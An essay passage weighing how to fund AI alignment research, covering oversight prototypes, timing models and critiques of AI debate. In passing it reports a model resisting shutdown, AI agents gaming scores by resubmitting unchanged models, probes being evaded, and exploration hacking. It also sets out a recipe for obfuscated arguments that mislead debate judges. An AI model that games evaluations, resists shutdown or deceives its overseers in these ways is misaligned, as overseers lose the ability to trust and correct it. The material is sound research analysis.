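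Anthropic's team still does some longer-term research on how models think and how what they learn in training carries over to new situations. Even in this research, the team can often tell quickly whether an idea helps. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a new version of a tool that reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers. The team had introduced the original tool the same year, and the tests it already had showed that the new version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

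### Prototypes of oversight methods

The same argument applies to scalable oversight. Leike observed that people had proposed such methods for years without knowing how well they worked or what it would take to make them work. For instance, a developer could give supervisors a list of written criticisms or an assistant they can question, but nobody knew which was better. Leike wanted to build prototypes and measure how well they performed.

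It is hard to find tasks on which to measure these methods. A good task comes from the real world, is too hard for people to judge unaided, and has a known right answer. But if people can't judge the answer, it isn't obvious how anyone would know which answer is right.

Leike recommended testing oversight methods by deliberately damaging good answers, an idea he credited to another researcher. Researchers take a real question and a model's answer to it, then add a subtle flaw so they know the new version is worse. In a randomised trial, each reviewer sees either the original or the damaged answer, with or without help from the oversight method, and has to say whether it contains the flaw. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted flaws without help and 50 with help. If help also leads them to report flaws in 40 of 100 original answers instead of 20, the method may just be making them suspicious.

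An audience member warned that the changes might leave traces unrelated to the flaw, and that reviewers or their AI assistants could learn to spot those traces. Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent. People may also plant flaws that are too easy to find. But Leike reported gains from AI-written critiques on ordinary summaries by models and by people, as well as on summaries with planted flaws.

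Leike's argument is compatible with funding debate now, but it supports spending more on working versions that researchers can compare with a simpler method than on proofs about debaters that nobody can yet build.

### When today's results stop applying

Irving objects that evidence from models people can check may be of little use for understanding models they can't. Some of the evidence for quick feedback supports his objection. In 2025 the DeepMind team found that reading a model's reasoning was surprisingly powerful, and used it to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. A year later, Anthropic changed course, partly because of that method's decline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

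The newer methods may not last either. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although the researchers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Leike similarly worried that a model might learn which tasks its supervisors can check and behave well only on those, and he didn't know how to prevent it.

Defenders of quick feedback can answer that measurement revealed the decline in how informative models' written reasoning is. Anthropic and OpenAI saw it by comparing one model with the next, and could then put more effort into other monitors. Researchers can also imitate future conditions by handicapping themselves. The DeepMind team suggests forbidding them to look at a model's outputs and letting them only show those outputs to a weaker model. A theorist who skips present models still has to make assumptions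 about future debaters and judges, with no experiment to correct them. The DeepMind team expects the first truly dangerous systems to look roughly like today's language models, and accepts that anyone who disagrees should put less value on its work and on almost all other experimental safety work.

This is a good answer if methods fail gradually. It is weaker against the sudden change that Irving fears, because the measurements rely on someone knowing the right answer. Planted flaws only partly avoid this problem, since someone has to think of each flaw and be sure that it makes the answer worse. A very capable model could make kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant, and the scores would then stay high after the method had stopped working.

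### What this position would fund

A funder who accepted this case would pay for monitors, investigations of real incidents, and repairs to tests that models have learned to recognise. They would also fund debate and critique experiments on problems with known answers, especially where the critic is already better than the judge at finding errors. A smaller share of the money would go to open-ended research, with a set date for checking whether it had produced useful results.

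This standard would exclude work that only improves an internal score, such as a sparse autoencoder's accuracy at reproducing activations. Experiments on very small models would need a convincing link to larger ones. Most of the theory Resolution is betting on would have difficulty qualifying, because a proof can quickly show whether an argument is valid but can't show that its assumptions fit a real model. The Google DeepMind team would still welcome a complicated theory if it produced a method that demonstrably worked.

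Some problems would have to wait, such as detecting deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words. The DeepMind team considers this extremely important, but it doesn't know what such models will look like and thinks it is usually best to return to a problem like this when there is something better to study. Waiting does little harm if the eventual solution is as simple as steering was for Sonnet 4.5. But if it takes as long to develop as the theory of debate has, researchers who wait for the right model will start too late.

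Charities also have to ask what their money would add, because AI companies already have reasons to fund work that helps with their current products. The companies also have better access to models and training data. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group succeeded partly because it was among the first to look inside new models and could see private training data. The team thinks outsiders can still contribute, since simple methods need less computing power. But METR's investigators could not question the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and a larger grant would not have given them that access.

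## The case for waiting until stronger AI can do the work

Some people would hold back most alignment funding for now, including money for proofs about debate and for monitors for today's models. They expect AI systems to soon do alignment research faster and more cheaply than people can. AI would then redo much of what research groups finish this year, and a funder who had waited could buy far more research with the same money.

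### When a late start finishes first

Astronomers faced a simpler version of this choice in the 1990s. The computing power available at a given price was doubling about every 18 months, a trend called Moore's law, so a team that started a long calculation immediately could finish later than one that waited and bought a faster machine. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a December 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, worked out when waiting would produce a result sooner.

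Suppose a job would take *W* years at today's speed, and speed doubles every *D* years. If a team waits *t* years before it buys a machine, it finishes at

*t* + *W*·2^(−*t*/*D*).

The total time is the wait plus the time the job takes on the new machine. For example, a job might take ten years if started now, while machine speed doubles every 18 months. A team that waits 18 months can do the job in five years, so it finishes 6.5 years from now. The team finishes earliest if it waits about 3.3 years. The job then takes about 2.2 years, and the team finishes about 5.5 years from now.

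If a job would take *W* years when started now, and the speed of the work doubles every *D* years, waiting finishes the job sooner only when *W* is greater than *D*/ln 2, which is about 2.2 years when *D* is 1.5. At the start, each day of waiting shortens the job by *W*·ln 2/*D* days. That is 4.6 days for a ten-year job, so the team should wait, but less than half a day for a one-year job, so the team should start immediately.

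The result depends on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument and warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation, which will fail at some point. If computer speeds stopped rising after one year, a team that bought its computers then would finish the ten-year job at about 7.3 years, while one that waited the planned 3.3 years would finish at about 9.6.

The formula also assumes that the team buys only one machine. If the team could switch to the newest machine at any time for free, it should start at once and would finish in about 3.7 years. A grant is like the single purchase, because a funder can't spend the same money twice. A researcher's time is more like the free upgrade, because someone who starts work on debate today can use each new AI model as it comes out. The formula is therefore a better argument for saving money than for telling researchers to do something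 else.

### Deadlines and slow steps

Unlike the astronomers' answer, which would be just as useful whenever it arrived, alignment research loses much of its value if it arrives after the systems it was meant to make safe. By the same arithmetic, a team with a deadline gets the most done by starting *D*/ln 2 years before it. If the deadline is three years away and speed doubles every 18 months, the best starting date is about ten months from now. But the team would get only 6% more done than if it started today, which is hardly worth the risk of misjudging the deadline.

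Some research steps also take the same time however fast the researcher thinks. An experiment on whether people can judge a debate has to wait for people to read it. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked on a task for days, so each test for them takes days. Other steps have to happen in order, so a group that starts late can't catch up just by adding more researchers, human or AI.

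A research group can do useful work while it waits, such as training people, collecting test problems or finding out which questions matter.

### Ord's analysis of timing

In a 2014 essay, Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered when work to reduce existential risk is worth most. His main reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may learn that another risk was greater, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

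Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. A change of direction helps more before people have gone far the wrong way. Skills last, so it makes sense to learn them at the start of a career. The benefits of bringing in more people or money can grow, and Ord guessed that one early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. He was less sure how much weight to give to research steps that must be done in sequence, but examples from business suggested allowing a couple of years at most for them.

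Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction and building up resources, and leave most of the direct research until afterward. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. His decade ended in 2024, and Irving now expects superintelligence within two or three years. With a date that close, Ord's reasoning supports doing the direct research now. Nearsightedness is still a problem for methods like debate, because nobody knows exactly what the future debaters will be like, but there is much less time left to find out.

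Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave another reason for early work, which Ord came to accept. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its safety, so each extra year of work makes a larger difference. Cotton-Barratt assumed that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. He then used estimates from colleagues to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. In the median estimates, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, work on it was 1.5 times as relevant, and the total effort was ten times smaller. Multiplying 0.22, 1.5 and 10 gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much.

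In a second model, which counted only the further work that today's work might attract, the later scenario came out about 50% more valuable. The estimates varied so much that using a different colleague's numbers could reverse the answer. Cotton-Barratt took this as a reason to consider both scenarios, and it is also a reason not to be sure that waiting is right.

### Whether early work adds or multiplies

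Cotton-Barratt's model requires an estimate of the total work people will do before the deadline. If AI systems do an enormous amount of research just before it, anything people do now might hardly matter. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a post from 2025, attributes the disagreement to two views of how human and AI work combine.

In the additive picture, alignment takes a certain amount of research, whether people or AI systems do it. Suppose people do 100 years' worth and AI systems then do the equivalent of 900. Ten more years of human work would raise the total by 1%. In the multiplicative picture, the usefulness of the AI systems' work is limited by how well people can direct them and judge what they produce. If those ten years improved people's understanding by 10%, the AI work would become 10% more useful, which would equal another 90 years of research.

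The post favours the multiplicative picture. One reader agreed from experience, saying that language models helped mainly with questions the reader could almost answer already, because wrong answers were then easy to spot. Another commenter doubted that human expertise would be the bottleneck for long, and thought developers would soon have a more powerful model that they couldn't use safely. This commenter would therefore work on scalable oversight, which would also help with every other problem. The post's author replied that nobody has a scientific way to measure the chance of catastrophe, so nobody could show that better oversight had reduced it.

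One reply is that three kinds of work shouldn't be postponed. The first is whatever AI needs before it can safely speed up research. The second is work on problems that AI won't speed up much, such as policy and very conceptual questions. The third is work on problems that a few years of effort could turn into something AI can solve quickly. Debate belongs in the first group because it is a form of oversight. Its theory may also belong in the third, since a precise conjecture gives an AI system something to prove. Someone who accepts most of the case for waiting could therefore still fund debate early.

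### The plan to hand research to AI

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), makes the strongest argument for relying on AI labour. The goal is to build what he, following Leike, calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that this should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the MVP and use it to finish faster. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP, which might then be able to do the rest.

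Carlsmith would begin with research that is easy to evaluate. The easiest kind tries to raise a measurable number. Ordinary science comes next, where people can test predictions and check the mathematics. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because, as in philosophy, people can judge it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do a huge amount of experimental alignment research, including research on better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

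A funder who plans to rely on AI later still has plenty to pay for now. Carlsmith warns that models have few examples of good alignment research to learn from and few experts to give them feedback. Developers would also have to set aside enough computing power, staff and time. If the funder spent nothing until stronger AI arrived, that AI would have less to work from.

### What AI researchers can already do

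Handing alignment research to AI already works fairly well when a score can measure progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Each test took about half an hour on a single chip. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

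Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault, and the agents had no access to the test questions. The score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it brought no improvement on just one of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one benchmark secret from the agents. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method improved the model on this benchmark too, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

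The comparison with people is less convincing than it first looks. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and gave each up to eight hours. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so more likely to be partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest. The agents were still far cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

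Chen and colleagues also ran 30 trials in which the agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which counts against the multiplicative picture, at least where a benchmark has already defined success. Earlier human research did seem to matter, though. In a test on a single fault, the agents achieved 29% of the possible improvement with a survey of past research and 21% without it. This is weak evidence because each condition was run only once. People had also chosen the faults and built the benchmarks, which gave the agents something to improve.

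In a trial closer to what developers would need, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 examples. The audit covered only the ten faults, so the trial can't show that the model was nearly as well aligned overall.

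Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate its results in ways their monitor would miss.

### Errors that survive review

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because researchers can measure them. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) write about research whose faults nobody can measure. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research aren't secretly working against anyone, the plan could still lead developers to deploy a dangerous model they believe is safe. Two of the paper's four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution, which is itself investing heavily in automated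 research.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI does the research needed to decide whether the next is safe to use. Developers can't test a powerful model by giving it real opportunities to cause harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Someone then has to judge how much those tests reveal about the model's behaviour in the world. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which means it has no clear standard of success and human judgement about it is wrong in systematic ways. Deciding which research to fund is another task of this kind.

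Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong would be about one in 170,000. But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 30% chance of being false, there could be a 30% chance that all ten are wrong. Each paper might look sound on its own, and a reviewer who missed the shared assumption would be far too confident.

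People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model also share blind spots. Some errors may be ones no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Later experiments expose errors like these in most sciences, but in alignment the first sign of an error could be a misaligned model already in use.

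There is little direct evidence so far that AI research is worse than human research in this respect. But the argument doesn't depend on every AI paper being bad, since a single mistaken safety assessment could be enough. The agents' success on benchmarks is weak evidence of how often such mistakes would happen.

### Who checks the oversight research

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get reliable work from AI on tasks that people can't judge. The first is to train AI systems on easier research tasks and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. Developers need some way to evaluate the harder work to find out whether it has. The second is scalable oversight, which is the research that people wanted to leave to the AI.

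Suppose an AI system invents a new form of debate and reports that it lets weak judges supervise very strong models. Developers need to know whether this is true for questions they can't answer themselves. If they had a reliable way to check, they would have much less need for the invention. If they use the new form of debate to check the evidence that it works, a flaw in it could keep them from finding out that it doesn't.

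Some of the work avoids this circularity. A computer can check a proof, and AI researchers could test a debate method on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, or research projects completed too recently for the model to have learned the results. But someone still has to judge whether a proof's assumptions fit real models, and whether success on checkable problems will carry over to questions nobody can answer.

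Developers could try to cross that gap in small steps, with each trusted model helping to check one only slightly more capable. This is more reasonable than trusting a superintelligence to check itself, but errors can build up. If each step had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten steps in a series were sound would be only about 60%. Existing oversight methods also lack a good way to combine evidence whose errors are related, and Bowkis and colleagues think debate has this weakness too.

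The case for waiting is weakest for scalable oversight. AI can do much of the labour, but people need a method they already trust before they can rely on the results. Somebody therefore has to develop and test such a method, not necessarily debate, before AI takes over most of the research.

### Less time on both sides

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", now expects AI to take over research soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The update puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

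The largest influence on the new forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

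The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median date for full automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes. A funder who had chosen a waiting period based on the December forecast would have had to abandon it within a year.

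If the November forecast is right, the capable models that these methods depend on may soon exist. Models that can replace the best AI researchers should also be much better at finding errors in each other's arguments, so a funder might see within a year or two whether debate works with strong debaters. These models could also run experiments that human researchers would never have had time for. But if they arrive that soon, there will be very little time beforehand to choose the rules of debate, train judges and build the test problems. The models that could do this work would be among the first that needed the oversight.

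AI may also speed up alignment research less than capabilities research. Chen and colleagues expect this because developers can usually measure capability gains quickly, while some alignment failures appear only in long runs. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and call for an industry-wide pause or slowdown. A slowdown would strengthen the case for waiting, because people would have more time to use AI researchers and check their work before the next generation arrived.

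Without one, a funder who waits is betting on a date that forecasters keep changing. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and research speed doubles every six months. The earlier formula implies that a funder with a single grant should wait until about nine months before the deadline. The grant would then buy as much research as 17 years at today's speed, compared with three years' worth if a research group started now and never upgraded its tools. But if superintelligence arrived after two years, a group that waited would not have started.

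## The case that stronger models will not make these methods work

Funders who would pay for debate now and those who would wait for stronger AI both expect better models to make it work. Sceptics don't, because a more capable model is better at both correcting and misleading a judge. If two debaters, Alice and Bob, improve together, Bob finds more of the flaws in Alice's arguments, but she also gets better at hiding them. Debate might then remain a bad method however capable models become. Much of the evidence for this view comes from people who wanted debate to succeed.

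### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran the human physics debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters understood physics, and the questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. (It stays the same.) One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one by whatever means worked. A judge who found the question confusing had ten minutes to read the debate and choose.

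The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. This is much harder than beating another method by a few points, but they thought debate would be trustworthy only if honest debaters had a clear advantage. Their early debates fell short of this target even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Debaters evading questions was an early problem. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. In each round the debaters made short claims and objected to each other's claims, and the next round dealt with only one of those objections. The last round was therefore very narrow, and whoever won it won the debate.

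Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording by making a claim in one round and later saying they had meant whatever suited them. The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debater will attack, so it can't tailor its answer. Developers can copy a model, but the team was working with people, so it had to replace the copy with a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.

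Barnes and Christiano list several more fixes in *Debate update*. Some debaters made claims that were each true but misleading together, so the new rules let an opponent dispute the overall impression. Others kept returning to the same question, so the team deducted points for choosing the next topic. Exaggerated confidence was harder to punish because, if a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. The team therefore scored the accuracy of the probabilities instead of just counting wins.

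They found no repair for the obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can find, and dishonest debaters could often build one.

### One misprint in 1,024 numbers

In the earlier example of the disputed sum, Bob could add up any block of numbers and see which half of Alice's total was false. Now suppose both debaters have only a copy of the list, in which one of the 1,024 numbers is 100 too high. The copy adds up to 512,400, but both debaters know from a record the judge can't check that the true total is 512,300. They therefore know there is a misprint, but neither knows where it is. The judge can look up one number in the original list.

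Alice defends a total of 512,400. She says the first half adds up to 256,000 and the second to 256,400. Bob knows that one of these figures is false, but he gets the same totals from his copy, so he has to guess. After ten guesses he reaches the misprint in one debate out of 1,024. In the other 1,023, the judge looks up a number that Alice has given correctly, and she wins.

The judge can't fix this by trusting Bob's suspicion. Suppose the copy is perfect and Alice is telling the truth, but Bob falsely insists there is a misprint somewhere. The judge sees a long argument, a vague objection and one number that checks out, just as before. Siding with Alice means accepting obfuscated arguments, but siding with Bob lets him defeat any long argument by complaining about it.

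Greater capability helps Bob only if it helps him find the misprint. Alice can double the length of the list by adding just one more halving, which cuts his chance in half again. Looking up more numbers at random doesn't help the judge much, since checking 100 of them would reveal the misprint only about 10% of the time. But if a sixth of the numbers had to be wrong before the conclusion changed, ten random checks would find an error about 84% of the time. Debate can therefore handle some long arguments, as long as a single mistake can't change their conclusions.

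### How to build an argument nobody can refute

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for defending a false claim in a debate. The debater picks a related statement that has about a 50% chance of being true. To argue that an unsafe bridge is safe, for example, she might pick the statement that its steel came from a certain supplier. She then argues that the steel did come from this supplier, and that if it did, the bridge is safe. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so exactly one of her two statements is false, but anyone unsure about the supplier can't tell which. She can split each statement again in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, only one of which is false.

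Barnes and Christiano also use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater can say that it has no factors below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows this can't be right, but may have to find a factor to show which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime, and the judge would then know that the honest debater's failure to find the error means little.

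As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument that looked just like an honest one for every physics question they were studying. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. One already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

A skilled physicist often recognises the right approach from experience but can't easily break that judgement into steps a beginner could check. A capable model may know many things in this way. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long for the model to write, even when the model's own calculation is short. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show an enormous argument was sound by leading a judge through small parts of it. They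 concluded that a judge can essentially trust only arguments the debaters have the computing power to verify. These might still include arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions would need longer or more fragile ones.

The OpenAI work convincingly shows that the trick is possible, but it can't show how often models would use it. Barnes and Christiano used a small set of questions and didn't report a success rate. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

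### Letting Bob admit that he doesn't know

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. Alice picks which part to debate next and says whether his estimate for it is too high or too low. In the final round, a person judges a small claim directly. Guan and Hou later tested this version.

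Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a false claim. Alice splits it into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and a person checks it. Nine times out of ten the part is true and she gains 0.1, the difference between 90% and certainty. Otherwise she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. She does no better by saying that 90% is too high. She can gain on average only if she knows something about the flaw that Bob's probabilities leave out.

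An honest Alice can still win if Bob lies about her claim. To stay consistent, he has to keep lying about its parts. Eventually he tells the truth and contradicts himself, or the person contradicts him in the last round, and Alice collects a reward. Rewards grow from round to round, so this reward outweighs anything she lost earlier.

The proof requires Alice to know the answer to every part of her honest argument. The argument must also be *stable*, which means that if each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of changing, where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is. If two thirds of the papers on a drug report that it works, the claim that most of them do has a *ρ* of 4. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 1,000, because one wrong step ruins it. The guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks by a factor of *ρ* at each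 level, so training on a fragile argument would take an enormous number of debates.

If Alice has only an unstable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and they think people should distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many vague claims. But requiring stability protects the judge from obfuscated arguments by also rejecting honest arguments that resemble them. The long physics arguments at OpenAI would probably not meet this requirement. Under the newer rules by Li and colleagues, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw either. He only has to know which parts of the argument matter most to the conclusion and choose among them at random. These rules also have trouble with fragile arguments.

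Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the fragile arguments might mostly be mathematical. Developers could then require computer-checked proofs for those arguments and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of independent evidence. Nobody has shown that the questions developers care about divide this way.

The result also gives little reason to expect training to work. It proves that a good Bob exists who needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, provided she splits each claim into a few parts. If she uses ten parts instead of two, the theorem's limit on his computing power is about 84 million times higher. The procedure that constructs this Bob needs the true answers, which developers wouldn't have, so they would have to hope that ordinary training finds him. In Guan and Hou's experiment with small models, training did not find him. The theory is also still changing, and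 the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Every debate ends with a human judge's decision, which may be wrong. If judges make random mistakes, developers can ask several and take the majority view. This doesn't help with *systematic errors*, which most judges share. Stronger debaters could make these errors more harmful because they would be better at finding the questions that judges get wrong.

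Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, offers a partial fix. He assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may therefore overrule the judge on up to that share of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds after he does.

It is hard to choose which questions to count when measuring a judge's error rate. People might be wrong about only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet. But debaters trained to win could steer most debates towards the strange questions that people get wrong, and the judge could then be wrong almost every time. A reader also asked how to measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. One suggestion was to use teams of experts with more time, but this helps only where experts can get closer to the truth.

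*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric alone can move a verdict. In the study, 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length, or repeated appeals to the first facts the judge had read. On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. No trick had a statistically significant effect on its own.

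The experiment probably overstates the effect of these tricks. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Debate is also supposed to give the opponent a chance to expose such tricks, but the researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged. However, they chose the tricks from a list, and a model trained on thousands of verdicts might find much more effective ones.

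Human judges are also far from the OpenAI team's target. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate were right only 57.6% of the time on questions with two possible answers. A weighted vote among several people was right 65.3% of the time. Discussion among judges was less reliable. When the judges on a panel were all alike, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed on diverse panels, so developers may be able to reduce some shared errors by choosing judges who differ.

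### Predicting oversight from chess ratings

The OpenAI experiments can't show how quickly oversight gets worse as models outgrow their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to predict results from players' past games. If the overseer has a rating of *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent has a rating of *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

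1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent therefore wins about one game in 11.

Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. They had the models play four games and gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponents. The researchers assume that as general ratings rise, skill at a game stays flat until models are capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once they can't play any better.

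Judges with higher general ratings did better on three of the four sets of debate questions, while stronger debaters did no better at defeating the judge. This is evidence against the idea that greater capability mainly helps the dishonest debater. It fits a simpler explanation, in which honest and dishonest debaters improve together, their gains cancel out, and the outcome depends on how good the judge is.

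The researchers then used the fitted lines to predict the success rate of a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, up to a model 400 points above the first. They chose the number of steps that gave the best chance of success. The success rate for debate was 51.7%, and it settled near 50% as the gap widened, so by this estimate debate at a gap of 400 points would be barely better than flipping a coin. The other three games had success rates of 9.4% to 13.5%, but this doesn't mean that debate is safer, because a player who moves at random almost never wins those games.

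The prediction for debate is much weaker evidence than the measurements. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, and each set of debate questions had just 20 items. The researchers also prompted the models to deceive rather than training them to.

A model like this can show whether the overseer or its opponent gains more from extra capability under a given set of rules. Developers could use it to compare designs and drop the ones that favour the opponent. But it can't predict a strategy that appears only above a certain level of skill. For example, a debater that learned to build obfuscated arguments might suddenly win far more often than the straight line implies.

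### How strong the models would be

Obfuscated arguments are a good reason to doubt that debate would work for arbitrarily strong models. Some researchers who want more work on scalable oversight share this doubt. They would use debate on models around or somewhat above human level, where they expect it to help.

Showing that debate is useless for models near human level is much harder. Building an obfuscated argument doesn't take superhuman ability, since the debaters at OpenAI were people. But many tasks for these models may involve arguments that are short enough to write out in full, or that rest on enough separate evidence that a few errors don't matter. Debate could improve supervision on these tasks even if it failed on others.

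Supporters can also reply that debate only has to work until a model it has made trustworthy can help develop a better method. Debate would then never be needed to supervise the strongest possible model.

Sceptics answer that nobody can say when debate will fail. The theorems don't give a level of capability at which developers should stop using it, and a judge who has accepted an obfuscated argument has no sign that anything is wrong, so developers might keep using debate after it stops working.

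Two kinds of failure are especially hard to predict because they involve models not behaving as intended. The debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which Engels and colleagues leave out of their study. A model might also deliberately avoid trying behaviour that training would reinforce, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what developers would have to show before they could rely on debate. They count exploration hacking among the major gaps and say that researchers know very little about how serious it is or how to prevent it.

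Researchers could look for the limit of debate by training models to sabotage work in a field where the experimenters know the truth, then checking whether debate exposes the sabotage. Supporters think such tests would teach us a lot about models slightly more capable than people. Sceptics expect to learn little about the next model, because it may be able to do something the last one couldn't. They would therefore spend less on improving the rules for debate and more on working out what any oversight method has to assume and how developers could tell when those assumptions no longer hold.

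## Whether debate has improved as models got stronger

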